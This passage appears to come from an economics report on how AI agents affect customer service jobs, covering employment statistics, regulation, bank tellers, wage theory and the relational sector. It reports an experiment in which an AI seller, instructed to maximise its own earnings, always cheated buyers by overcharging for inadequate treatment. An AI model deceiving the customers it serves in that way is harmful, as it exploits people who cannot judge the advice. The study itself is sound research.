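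In the earlier bank example, a single seller earned $5,400 per 1,000 customers from a human-service tier. Suppose a law now gives every customer free access to a person, but still lets the bank charge for something better, such as an immediate answer from an experienced adviser. If customers value this upgrade at anywhere from $0 to $15 and it costs $5, the bank's best price is $10. A third of customers buy it, and the bank earns about $1,700 per 1,000 customers. But the bank now has to pay for a supervisor and scheduling anyway, so the tier no longer has to cover those costs, and a small bank might keep offering it.

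Such laws also make it harder to tell whether customers value human service. If Spanish companies still employ people on their phone lines in 2030, that won't be evidence that customers would pay for human service. Waiting times well below the legal limit would be better evidence, because the law doesn't require them.

### The case against a legal minimum

The strongest objection is that everyone pays for a service that only some people want. In the bank example, human service costs $24 a year per customer, and customers value it at anywhere from $0 to $60. If every bank had to provide it and raised its fees by $24, the 40% of customers who value it at less than that would be worse off. Customers who would otherwise have to pay $42 for it in a separate tier would gain. If most people kept using the AI agent and the cost were only $10 per customer, one customer in six would be worse off.

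The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, makes a similar argument against the FCC's proposal. It says the rules would raise the price of phone and internet service because salary costs in the United States are more than 20 times those in some other countries. It also expects longer queues, because transferred customers would need a second agent and might have to explain their problem again. The Chamber says many companies find that their foreign call centres solve problems at least as well as their American ones, but it gives no figures. It also argues that the FCC has no legal authority over call centres, which could stop the rules even if the FCC adopts them.

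A legal minimum can also preserve poor service. A time limit is much easier to check than whether the person who answers can do anything. A company could meet Spain's time limit with badly paid staff who can only apologise, and would have to keep paying them even after its AI agent had become better at solving problems. Spain tries to prevent this by requiring trained staff and banning generic replies to complaints. But training doesn't give staff the authority to issue refunds, and some companies have reason to withhold that authority.

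The rules will cost much less for companies that intended to keep people as a backup, because they only have to answer faster. If Spanish customers behave like the participants in Kagan and colleagues' experiments, guaranteeing a three-minute wait could also get more of them to try the AI first.

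## What has happened to customer service jobs so far?

Laws requiring firms to offer a human agent are too new to have affected employment much, so the figures so far mostly reflect firms' own choices. The United States had 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8%, while total employment rose 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Worldwide, call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. But outsourcing companies in the Philippines kept hiring and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

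### Counting American representatives

The fall of 130,180 comes from a survey of employers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) explains that the May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of responses, collected every six months from November 2022. If the bureau built the May 2024 estimates the same way, the two years share four rounds, and the two new rounds replaced ones from three years earlier. The survey therefore spreads a sudden change over several years of estimates. The 4.8% is probably closer to an average yearly loss since 2022 than to the loss between May 2024 and May 2025.

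The bureau also surveys households, with quite different results. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, puts the number of full-time representatives at 2.16 million in 2023, 1.94 million in 2024 and 1.93 million in 2025. Nearly all of the fall came between 2023 and 2024. The household survey picks up changes faster, but its sample is smaller, so a one-year change in a single occupation can be largely due to chance.

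| Count | Who it covers | Latest level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US employer survey | Full-time and part-time employees | 2.60 million (May 2025) | −4.8% in a year |
| US household survey | Full-time employees only | 1.93 million (2025) | −0.4% in a year, −10.6% since 2023 |
| US official projections | Employees and the self-employed | 2.67 million (2025) | −5% expected by 2035 |
| Call centres worldwide | One company's estimate of headcount | — | −5.3% since December 2023 |
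| Philippine contact centres and related services | Workers at outsourcing companies | 1.68 million (2025) | about +3.7% in 2025 |

The household figures also show a hiring boom, with full-time employment rising by 343,000 between 2020 and 2023. Two-thirds of that increase had gone by 2025, which left the occupation about where it was in 2018 and 2019. Even without AI, firms letting go of staff they hired during and after the pandemic could explain much of the American fall. But that doesn't fully explain why the occupation's rapid growth before the pandemic, from 1.55 million full-time workers in 2014 to 1.98 million in 2019, has not resumed.

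### Official projections and Forrester's forecast

In July 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) projected that the number of customer service representatives would fall by 153,700, or 5.5%, over the decade, and named AI as one of the causes. That would be a drop from about 2.8 million jobs in 2024 to 2.65 million in 2034. But the bureau's next projections, published in August, put the 2025 level at 2,666,000, so the occupation had lost almost as many jobs in one year as the bureau had expected it to lose in ten.

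*The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, a blog post by Lewis for a company that sells voice AI, cites a larger figure from a CMP Research report, which is that more than 218,000 roles disappeared between 2024 and 2025. That number seems to come from subtracting the employer survey's 2025 count, 2,595,750, from the 2024 count behind the projections, which includes the self-employed. The employer survey alone gives a loss of 130,180, though the post's headline about the forecast is roughly right.

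The new projection is for a further loss of 141,800 jobs, or 5%, by 2035. That is about 14,000 a year, a ninth of the latest annual fall. The projected decline is slow because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress at its historical rate. The bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) explains that it makes this assumption because it has no data on how much AI will raise productivity in each industry. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before. The projection is therefore not evidence that AI will be an ordinary technology, since it is based on that assumption.

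Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on technology, expects larger changes. Its *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* forecasts that office and administrative support, which includes customer service, will account for 38% of the American jobs lost to generative AI by 2030. The 38% is a share of the jobs lost, not of all office jobs. If AI eliminated a million jobs, 380,000 of them would be office jobs, or about 2% of the roughly 19 million in that group. Forrester gives no separate figure for customer service in the report, and it describes estimates of job losses as "all over the place".

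Forrester analysed customer service jobs using official data on tasks, employment and pay, along with job advertisements on Indeed. There are about 10% fewer advertisements for these jobs than before the pandemic, but more advertisements for jobs overall. This is reasonable evidence that firms are hiring fewer representatives, though it can't show why. Forrester also expects many contact centres to automate less than they plan, because their records are incomplete or their software doesn't connect to the systems that hold customers' accounts.

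### Why the Philippines kept growing

The Philippine outsourcing industry employs 1.9 million people, including those in IT and back-office work. Contact centres and related business services employ 1.68 million of them, after adding about 60,000 workers in 2025. Both figures come from the industry's own association.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, takes this growth as a sign that AI is helping the industry. As Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*, Slok argues that companies buy more call-centre work when AI makes it cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Slok also points to falling unemployment in the Philippines and India, but this is weak evidence because outsourcing is a small part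 of either economy and the comparison starts in 2021, when the pandemic had raised unemployment.

In July 2026 the Philippine outsourcing industry's association cut its 2028 employment target from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million, a range that allows for a smaller workforce than in 2025. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that employment should grow more slowly than revenue in 2026, by 3.6% compared with 5.3%, because companies rely more on automation and clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours worked. The lower target isn't proof of an AI shock, because reaching 2.5 million would have taken growth of 9.6% a year, which looked unlikely anyway.

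Philippine totals may also miss some losses because companies there can suspend workers for up to six months without formally dismissing them, an arrangement known as floating status. Ammachchi reports an allegation that the outsourcing company TTEC suspended at least 1,500 people across several sites, and former employees say they lost their jobs after Verizon ended its contract. If the association's count includes suspended workers, it overstates employment.

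Customer service jobs can grow in the Philippines while falling worldwide if the country is taking work from elsewhere. Revelio Labs found that the decline began in high-income countries, and lower pay in the Philippines gives firms a strong reason to move jobs there. Rogelberg reports that Philippine call-centre workers earn from about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States.

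Offshoring to the Philippines can't explain most of the American loss. Even if all 60,000 new Philippine jobs had come from the United States, they would account for less than half of the 130,180 jobs lost. Other countries may have taken some of the rest. But moving a job abroad leaves the worldwide total about the same, and Revelio's total has now fallen from a year earlier in eight consecutive quarters, after never doing so in the previous 62. The latest fall was the steepest. So firms worldwide seem to need fewer people for this work.

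Revelio also compared call centres with other office work in middle-income countries. Employment in the two grew together until the release of ChatGPT. Since then, it has stalled or declined in call centres while other office work has kept growing. The timing fits AI as the cause, but it also fits the unwinding of the pandemic hiring boom, which began at about the same time. Revelio estimates headcounts largely from online professional profiles, which call-centre workers may be slow to update.

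### Young workers and the "canaries" study

The most discussed evidence on AI and jobs is about young workers in general. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, all at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with.

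Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%). With data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and the study found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. The 19% covers many occupations, from software development to customer support, so it isn't an estimate for call centres.

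The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Customer service can easily shrink this way because many workers leave each year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings a year for representatives, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working. Employment could fall by 130,180 without layoffs if firms left fewer than half of those openings unfilled. This also explains why so few firms appear in the news for cutting customer service jobs, and why surveys of firms that rehired after AI layoffs cover only a small part of the decline.

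Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Customer service uses AI in both ways, as agents that answer customers and as assistants for staff.

### Critics of the study

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and some economists think this explains the weak hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that occupations exposed to AI are generally less sensitive to interest rates. The gap between the most and least exposed groups is about 18 percentage points whether or not they adjust for that sensitivity, and it kept widening after rates had peaked. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler blame remote work, which may make inexperienced staff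 harder to train. Adjusting for remote work greatly weakens the link with AI in their data, which come from online profiles and job advertisements. The same adjustment makes little difference in the payroll data, and nobody has fully explained why the results differ.

The objection about education is harder to dismiss. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the 18-point gap to 9 points, which is only marginally significant. Recent graduates, whose studies the pandemic disrupted, may be less attractive to employers. Or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at what people learn from textbooks. Among occupations with few graduates, which are more relevant to customer service, exposed jobs still did worse than others, and the gap extended to workers up to age 30. Customer service jobs typically require only a high school diploma, so experience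 may protect these workers less than it protects programmers.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Young workers in these jobs have seen a relative decline of about 30 points since mid-2020, of which about 13 reversed that boom. The other 17 took them below their pre-pandemic position, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

ADP's sample also has too many large firms and AI-exposed jobs to represent the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, where it could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services and disagree mainly on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. Applying the 19% to the whole country would be risky, but the direction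 of the effect looks right.

Occupations exposed to AI don't necessarily lose jobs. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) found in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, that the occupations where AI is most applicable gained jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024. Customer service is one of those occupations, so exposure alone doesn't explain its decline since 2023. Another factor may be how easily firms can hand a whole customer contact over to software.

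### Pay and the work that remains

If firms were starting to sell human service as a better product, they might pay more for people who provide it well, but there is little sign of this. Forrester reports that customer service pay has stagnated since May 2025. The median wage that month was about 12% below the median for all occupations, and it was $17.68 an hour at the business support firms that run call centres for other companies.

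There is conflicting evidence on how AI affects pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay barely differed between more and less exposed jobs. By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from Apollo, reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok estimate the annual loss at $28 billion across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, so they seem to mean that pay is 6.7% lower than it would have been. For service workers, they report a 24.3% decline. A loss that large should be obvious in payroll records, so this figure is hard to believe without further evidence.

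Average pay can also rise when nobody gets a raise. Suppose a call centre has ten new agents on $18 an hour and ten experienced ones on $24, an average of $21. If five of the new agents leave and are not replaced, the average rises to $22. So if average pay stays flat while a workforce loses junior staff, pay for comparable workers may have fallen.

Forrester reports that firms need fewer beginners and expect more of the staff they keep, who handle complicated cases, persuade customers to stay and supervise AI. This matches how Klarna and Alibaba divided the work, but there is little good data on the mix of tasks across the industry.

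Such a shift would help explain why employment has fallen so much less than one might expect from AI agents' resolution rates. In an invented example, a firm gets 100 contacts, 60 easy ones that take four minutes each and 40 hard ones that take twelve, so its staff work 720 minutes. If an AI agent takes over 40 of the easy contacts, the staff handle 40% fewer contacts but work only 22% less, or 560 minutes. If cheaper and quicker service then led customers to get in touch 29% more often, with the same mix of easy and hard contacts, the staff would be as busy as before. This is the most plausible version of Slok's argument, and it depends on the AI agent not learning to handle the hard contacts.

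Losing the easy contacts also makes it harder to train new representatives, who usually get two to four weeks of training and then learn on simple requests. The economist JC Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times that firms will need paid apprenticeships if software takes over that work, because otherwise they will demand experienced staff while removing the way people gain experience.

Workers who leave call centres in middle-income countries rarely move up. Revelio found that 10.8% of those who change jobs reach technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

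### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Timing is the best reason to doubt that AI caused most of the fall in American customer service jobs. The official count stops in May 2025 and includes responses from as early as November 2022. In August 2024, Taobao's AI agent finished only about 2% of the platform's chats without help. A few firms, including Klarna, automated earlier, but they were too few to noticeably change the national total. Salesforce's cut of about 4,000 support jobs equals only 3% of the American fall, and some of those jobs may have been in other countries.

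Older technology has also contributed to the decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline to self-service systems, social media and mobile apps, which let customers check a balance or return a parcel without talking to anyone. A bank needs fewer staff whether it improves its app or installs an AI agent, and the employment figures don't show which change caused the reduction.

However, AI can reduce employment before it does any of the work. A manager who expects software to take over in a year has good reason not to replace people who leave now. Commonwealth Bank cut jobs because of what it expected its voice bot to do. If many firms stopped hiring for the same reason, AI caused those job losses even though it wasn't answering the calls, and some of the jobs may come back if the software works less well than expected.

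Comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't would help, but adopters differ in other ways. For example, a company in trouble may both install an AI agent and cut staff. ADP's records don't identify employers, so they don't allow this comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared states instead, and found that young workers in jobs exposed to AI fared worst in the states that use Claude most. This suggests AI may have contributed, but those states may also have more technology firms and more remote work.

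The best-supported conclusion is that companies in rich countries are hiring fewer people for customer service, and that neither offshoring to the Philippines nor interest rates explain most of the change. AI has certainly replaced some representatives, since firms such as Klarna and Salesforce have moved large numbers of conversations from people to software. But it probably explains less than half of the fall in American jobs up to May 2025, and the end of the hiring boom probably explains more. AI's share has probably grown since then, because AI agents have become much better and the worldwide decline that Revelio measures has steepened, even though the effects of the boom's end should have passed. The May 2026 employer survey, which the bureau should publish in 2027, will be the first official count to include responses from when AI agents were resolving most of the contacts they received.

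## Why would the effect on jobs differ between firms and industries?

The national count of customer service representatives includes people who trace parcels for an online shop, explain insurance policies and book hospital appointments. The Bureau of Labor Statistics ranks the whole occupation among the 206 most exposed to AI. The ranking measures where AI can help with or complete tasks, not which jobs will disappear, TechInformed reports. Employment in similar jobs has already diverged. Of 18 occupations exposed to AI, medical secretaries and assistants grew fast in the year to May 2025, while the other 17 together lost 1.6% of their jobs, according to the Daily Herald.

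Differences like this depend less on what AI can do than on the firm's customers and on why they get in touch.

### Routine contacts and costly mistakes

AI agents remove more work where more contacts are routine. In the earlier example, the firm's easy contacts last four minutes and its hard ones twelve. If its AI agent settles two-thirds of the easy contacts, the staff's workload falls by 5% when 20% of contacts are easy, by 22% when 60% are, and by 50% when 90% are.

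Retailers should lose customer service staff early because many of their customers have simple requests, such as tracking or returning a parcel. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects less demand for representatives "especially in retail trade" (quoted in Contact Center Pipeline, 2025). But on the shopping platform Taobao, under a tenth of chats in 2024 were standard enough for its AI agent to handle, presumably because customers could already track parcels themselves. AI has fewer simple requests left to take over in industries that automated them years ago.

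Customer service jobs are safer where mistakes are expensive, as long as people make fewer of them than AI does. In Tannenbaum's sales trial, a chat cost $3.34 less with AI than with a person. At that saving, an AI agent that makes two more mistakes per 100 chats than staff do saves money only if a mistake costs less than $167. Replacing a lost parcel usually costs less than that, but wrongly telling a patient that their insurance covers an operation can cost thousands.

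The limit is lower for short contacts because automating them saves less labour. A drive-through order might take a minute, or 50 cents of a worker's time at $30 an hour. With the same two extra mistakes per 100 orders, each mistake would have to cost less than $25 for automation to save money. At McDonald's, a wrong order that held up a line of cars could easily cost more. If software came to make fewer mistakes than people, firms would have most reason to automate the contacts where mistakes cost most.

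### Is the contact what customers are buying?

Travellers used to call a travel agent because they needed a ticket. Booking sites let them buy tickets without talking to anyone, and more than 210,000 travel agent jobs disappeared, according to an older Brookings article. Similarly, customers who call about a phone bill want a correct bill and would rather not have to call.

People go to a restaurant partly to be served, so a restaurant that removes its waiters removes some of what it sells. Jobs there should last longer than cashiers' jobs, because customers deal with a cashier only to pay. The recovery at Starbucks fits this, though the chain changed much else at the same time. Official projections are also consistent with it. The Roosevelt Institute cites one of about 200,000 more fast-food and counter workers by 2034, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest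 job declines* projects 200,600 fewer cashiers by 2035.

However, fast-food workers also cook, pack and clean, and they talk to most customers for only a few seconds. The projected growth probably has more to do with how hard kitchens are to automate than with customers wanting human contact.

### Customers who can leave, and customers worth keeping

A firm that replaces its staff with software saves money but may lose customers. At the bank in the earlier example, human service costs $24 more per customer a year. If each customer is worth $300 in future profit, removing the staff is profitable as long as fewer than eight in 100 leave because of it. If each is worth $3,000, it is profitable only if fewer than eight in 1,000 do.

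Firms whose customers can't easily leave are therefore likely to automate early, even if their AI agents are poor. Phone companies are a clear example, since one like Verizon could charge $7 for using a human agent. Firms with a few very profitable customers are likely to keep human agents longest.

Customers' ability to switch firms protects service jobs only if they consider service when choosing a firm. Airline passengers can switch carriers on every trip, but they probably choose by fare and schedule and think about customer service only when a storm grounds their flight, so an airline with a poor AI agent might lose very few customers in a year of good weather.

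### Cash machines and bank tellers

Cheaper service could also lead customers to use it more, and if use grew enough, firms would need as many staff as before. Optimists often cite bank tellers. In Fortune (2026), the chief economist of the investment firm Vanguard points out that cash machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed but also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches, and the total number of tellers stayed broadly stable from 1980 to 2010.

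Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, reports that a transaction cost a bank 27 cents at a machine and $1.07 with a teller, and that the average number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to about 13. Banks would then have needed 62% more branches to employ the same number of tellers. They did open many branches, but partly because deregulation let them expand, so cheaper service explains only part of the increase.

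Bessen, an economist who made the example famous, writes that the tellers' work also shifted from handling cash toward dealing with people, because a teller who knew the customers could sell them profitable services. In 2010 this would have looked like good evidence that banks keep employees for their relationships with customers once machines do the routine work.

But smartphones then let customers bank without visiting a branch. The number of full-time tellers fell 51%, from 332,000 in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022. The number of US branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has fallen by roughly 20,000 since, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). That is a drop of only about 22%, so banks also cut the number of tellers in the branches they kept. Few customers seem to have valued the relationship enough to keep visiting.

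The number of bank tellers has fallen much faster than the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast. In 2016 there were 502,700, including part-timers, and the Bureau projected an 8% fall by 2026, according to a copy of its old entry on CareerPlanner. By 2025 there were 339,200, about a third fewer. The Bureau now projects another 13% fall by 2035, partly because video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches.

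Customers' reluctance to use cash machines also faded. Citibank spent $50 million on the machines in 1977, but most customers at one branch in Queens, New York, preferred to queue for a teller. The United States had 31 machines per million people in 1975 and 1,135 in 2000.

An AI agent that answers the easy calls on a bank's phone line takes over routine work, as cash machines did. Staff could keep their jobs if quicker service brought in more calls that need a person. This is most likely where long queues put callers off, or where a firm previously couldn't afford a phone line. It is less likely for billing errors, since making it easier to complain doesn't create more errors.

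The customer's own AI assistant is a closer parallel to the smartphone. If the assistant could settle an $80 card dispute directly with the bank's software, the customer would have no reason to call, however good the bank's staff were.

Demand can also grow for reasons unrelated to technology, and this protects jobs in health care. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports a projection of 847,300 more home health and personal care aides by 2035, about one in seven of all the new jobs the government expects. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the sector's growth to an ageing population and chronic illness. The same causes probably explain the growing number of medical secretaries.

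### Does AI take the simple tasks or the hard ones?

Automation can move jobs and pay in opposite directions, and which one rises depends on the tasks it takes over. Autor and Thompson (*Expertise*, 2025) argue that when a machine takes over an occupation's simple tasks, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. When it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job and pay falls.

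Their main example is accounting and inventory clerks, whose routine work computers took over. Accounting clerks lost simple work such as basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled work, such as computing prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
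| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Pay in the table is adjusted for inflation. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured how much expertise a task needs by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18%, according to their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026).

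AI's effect on call-centre agents could depend on which tasks it takes over. If an AI agent handles simple tasks, such as resetting passwords and tracking orders, there would be fewer staff, but those who remain would handle disputes and unusual cases and should earn more. An assistant like Alibaba's takes over the hard task of diagnosing the problem and suggesting a solution. Alibaba's weakest workers gained most from it, so a firm using such an assistant could hire people with less experience, including cheaper workers abroad.

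If customers come to pay for human contact, this argument suggests that workers may see little of the money. Autor and Thompson count greeting customers among the tasks that almost anyone can do. If software solved the problem and a person supplied the friendly voice, millions of people could do the job, so the firm would not need to pay well. Workers would gain more if customers wanted a rarer skill, such as calming someone who has just lost their savings to a scam.

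American evidence fits neither version neatly. The number of representatives has fallen, as expected if AI takes the simple tasks, but Forrester reports stagnant pay. Firms may be using both kinds of AI at once, with opposite effects on pay. Autor and Thompson also found that occupations that simply lost tasks shrank without a fall in pay, which matches the American evidence more closely.

The theory also assumes that when an occupation's output gets cheaper, customers buy enough extra to raise total spending on it. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that firms may instead have run out of bookkeeping for accounting clerks to do. The number of complaints to handle seems likely to be limited in a similar way. If so, AI that takes over the hard tasks would not bring the extra jobs that inventory clerks saw.

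Autor and Thompson also doubt that people and AI will share customer service work for long. In chess, teams of people and computers briefly beat either alone, until the computers became so good that human partners added nothing. They suggest that customer service may be following the same path.

### Advice that customers cannot judge

Workers might keep their jobs longer where customers can't tell whether they are getting good advice. A car owner may not know whether the brakes need replacing, and a borrower may not know which mortgage suits them. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, tested whether buyers in this position trust people more than AI.

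In the experiment, each buyer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. A buyer whose problem is solved earns 10 points minus the price, and a buyer who stays away gets 1.6 points. The seller can see which problem the buyer has and chooses between an expensive treatment that solves both kinds and a cheap one that solves only the small kind. With no rules, a seller can provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

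About 900 American participants acted as buyers. With no rules, 66% of them went to a seller when the sellers were people, compared with 44% to 50% when the sellers were AI. The buyers had good reason to distrust the AI, which was instructed to care only about the seller's earnings and always cheated. In one version it charged 5 points for a treatment that worked half the time, so buyers gained nothing on average and would have done better to stay away. Most human sellers were honest, although about 30% intended to cheat at least one buyer.

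This advantage disappeared when a rule required sellers to solve the problem. About 78% of buyers then approached a seller, whether the seller was human or AI. Liability rulings like the one against Air Canada make AI service more expensive for firms, but they may also make customers more willing to accept it.

Disclosure also mattered. In another version, human sellers could delegate to an AI and choose its goal, and most delegated. Where there were no rules and buyers couldn't see the goal, 20% of these sellers picked an AI that aimed to maximise the buyer's and seller's combined earnings. When buyers could see the goal, 58% of these sellers picked such an AI, and fewer buyers chose human sellers. So buyers seem to have cared more about the seller's motives than about whether the seller was human.

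The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and strangers who dealt with each other once. A real bank has a reputation to protect, and its customers can't be sure that its AI follows the goal the bank advertises. The results still suggest that people will keep jobs in financial, medical or repair advice longer where liability is weak and firms can't prove what they told their AI to do.

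Firms may replace human advisers too soon because AI sellers can earn more at buyers' expense. With no rules, AI sellers earned between 5.2 and 10 points per group of buyers, compared with 3.2 for human sellers, even though fewer buyers came.

### Seven lines of work compared

The ratings below are rough judgments for a typical firm.

| | Routine contacts | Cost of a mistake | Is contact the product? | Ease of leaving | Value of a customer | Would cheaper service create more human work? |
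|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Many | High for loans | Only for advice | Low | Varies widely | Little |
| Telecoms | Many | Low | No | Low | Medium | A little, where queues are long |
| Airlines | Many | High when flights fail | Partly, on board | High | High for frequent flyers | Little |
| Shops | Many | Low | Rarely | High | Low | Little |
| Restaurants | Nearly all | Low, but it delays others | Partly | High | Low | Some, through more visits |
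| Software support | Mixed | High for businesses | No | Low | High for businesses | Some |
| Care | Few | Very high | Largely | Low | High | Yes |

The next table gives the prediction that follows for human jobs, with recent evidence.

| | Predicted effect on human jobs | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | Large losses on phone lines and at counters, few among advisers | The number of tellers is still falling, and Lunar's AI finishes 80% of sessions alone |
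| Telecoms | Early and large losses, even where the AI is poor | Thin: Verizon ended a contract with the outsourcing firm TTEC, according to former staff |
| Airlines | Losses on bookings, with people kept for disruption and frequent flyers | Little specific to service jobs |
| Shops | Large losses among cashiers and online support | Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 6.5% fewer cashiers by 2035 |
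| Restaurants | Small losses, mostly at the till | Starbucks added staff, and its sales recovered |
| Software support | Large losses, with experts kept for the hardest cases | Salesforce cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 |
| Care | Growth | Axios reports a projection of 847,300 more aides by 2035 |

The official projections in the table assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, so they would be too optimistic about cashiers if AI improves quickly.

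Software support is the most informative case because the reasons for keeping people and for replacing them conflict there. Salesforce cut support staff even though its business customers are valuable and a mistake can shut down their work, both of which should have protected those jobs. It reports nearly identical satisfaction scores for AI and people. Valuable customers give a firm reason to provide the best service it can, but that service need not come from a person.

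### Budget and premium firms

In the two-quality market described earlier, one firm sells cheap AI service and a rival sells human service, so we should expect budget firms to lose the largest share of their customer-facing staff. They may not lose the most jobs, because they start with fewer staff. For example, if a budget airline cut 60% of its 200 agents, it would lose 120 jobs, while a full-service airline that cut 20% of its 2,000 agents would lose 400.

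Firms in the middle of the market may be the most likely to make deep cuts to customer service jobs. They employ many service staff because customers have always expected it, but they can't charge extra for human service.

Even premium firms have reason to automate customer interactions that add nothing to the experience. A luxury hotel can keep its doorman while software handles its bookings, much as Starbucks plans to automate order entry but not the barista's job. So premium and budget firms may differ more in which jobs they keep than in how many.

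A firm may also keep people because it is slow to automate. Only the largest American banks had mobile apps in 2010, small community banks were the slowest to adopt them, and by 2019 only 80% of banks offered one, according to SMU's *How Mobile Tech Infrastructure Has Forever Changed Competition in Banking* (2025). A community bank with friendly tellers in 2015 may have been selling human service, or it may not yet have built an app. Small firms can now pay AI agents for each problem they resolve, so they may automate sooner than they did with apps. If they still keep their staff, that would be better evidence that they are offering human service as a premium.

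### Predictions that data could already refute

If the share of routine contacts matters most, retail should have lost a larger percentage of its customer service representatives since 2023 than insurance or health care. Researchers could check this now, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics breaks down employment in each occupation by industry. They would have to adjust for each industry's growth, since growth in health care would make job losses there smaller regardless of how many contacts are routine.

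If AI is taking mainly the simple tasks, pay for the remaining representatives should rise relative to other jobs, but it hasn't so far. If relative pay stays flat for a few more years while AI agents take over most routine contacts, that would be strong evidence against applying Autor and Thompson's theory to customer service. Payroll records that follow the same workers would be the fairest test, because average pay also rises when junior staff leave.

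Cheaper service does not appear to be creating enough new human work to offset the losses across call centres as a whole, because Revelio's worldwide total has fallen for eight quarters. It could still do so in particular industries, most plausibly software support, where many small firms could offer phone support for the first time.

Banks have already tried to turn routine service into relationship selling, and the number of full-time teller jobs fell by half in 12 years. Supporters of the idea could argue that tellers were the wrong people to sell loans, and that banks moved customer relationships to better-paid advisers. If so, the number of personal bankers and loan officers per customer should have held steady or risen as teller jobs declined, which banks could check in their staffing records.

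## Could a taste for human service sustain jobs in the long run?

Bank customers stopped using tellers once a phone could do the same job. But the economist Alex Imas thinks that as people get richer, they could shift their spending towards the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what customers pay for. Human service could then employ many people in the long run, though not necessarily in call centres.

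### From cheaper goods to human jobs

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that as AI automates the production of ordinary goods and services, their prices fall and people can buy more with the same income. As people get richer in this way, they spend a growing share of their money on things like restaurant meals, teaching and therapy. Firms can't fully automate these services without losing part of what customers pay for, so workers move into them from the automated industries.

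Farming is the precedent. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do today. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on other things. Workers moved into factories and then services. Farming's share of the economy shrank even though it produced more.

Rich households already spend a larger share of their budgets on relational goods and services. In 2022, the top fifth of American households by income spent 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas expects the pattern to last because people want what others can't have, and that wish is harder to satisfy than hunger. The main evidence for this is the auctions of exclusive shirts and prints described earlier.

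Imas claims only that the relational sector would remain a substantial part of the economy in rich countries. The claim assumes that AI can replicate most human production, which Imas calls "a big if". Imas also accepts that workers' share of national income may well shrink, and that land, energy and computing power may absorb a lot of spending too.

### What history supports

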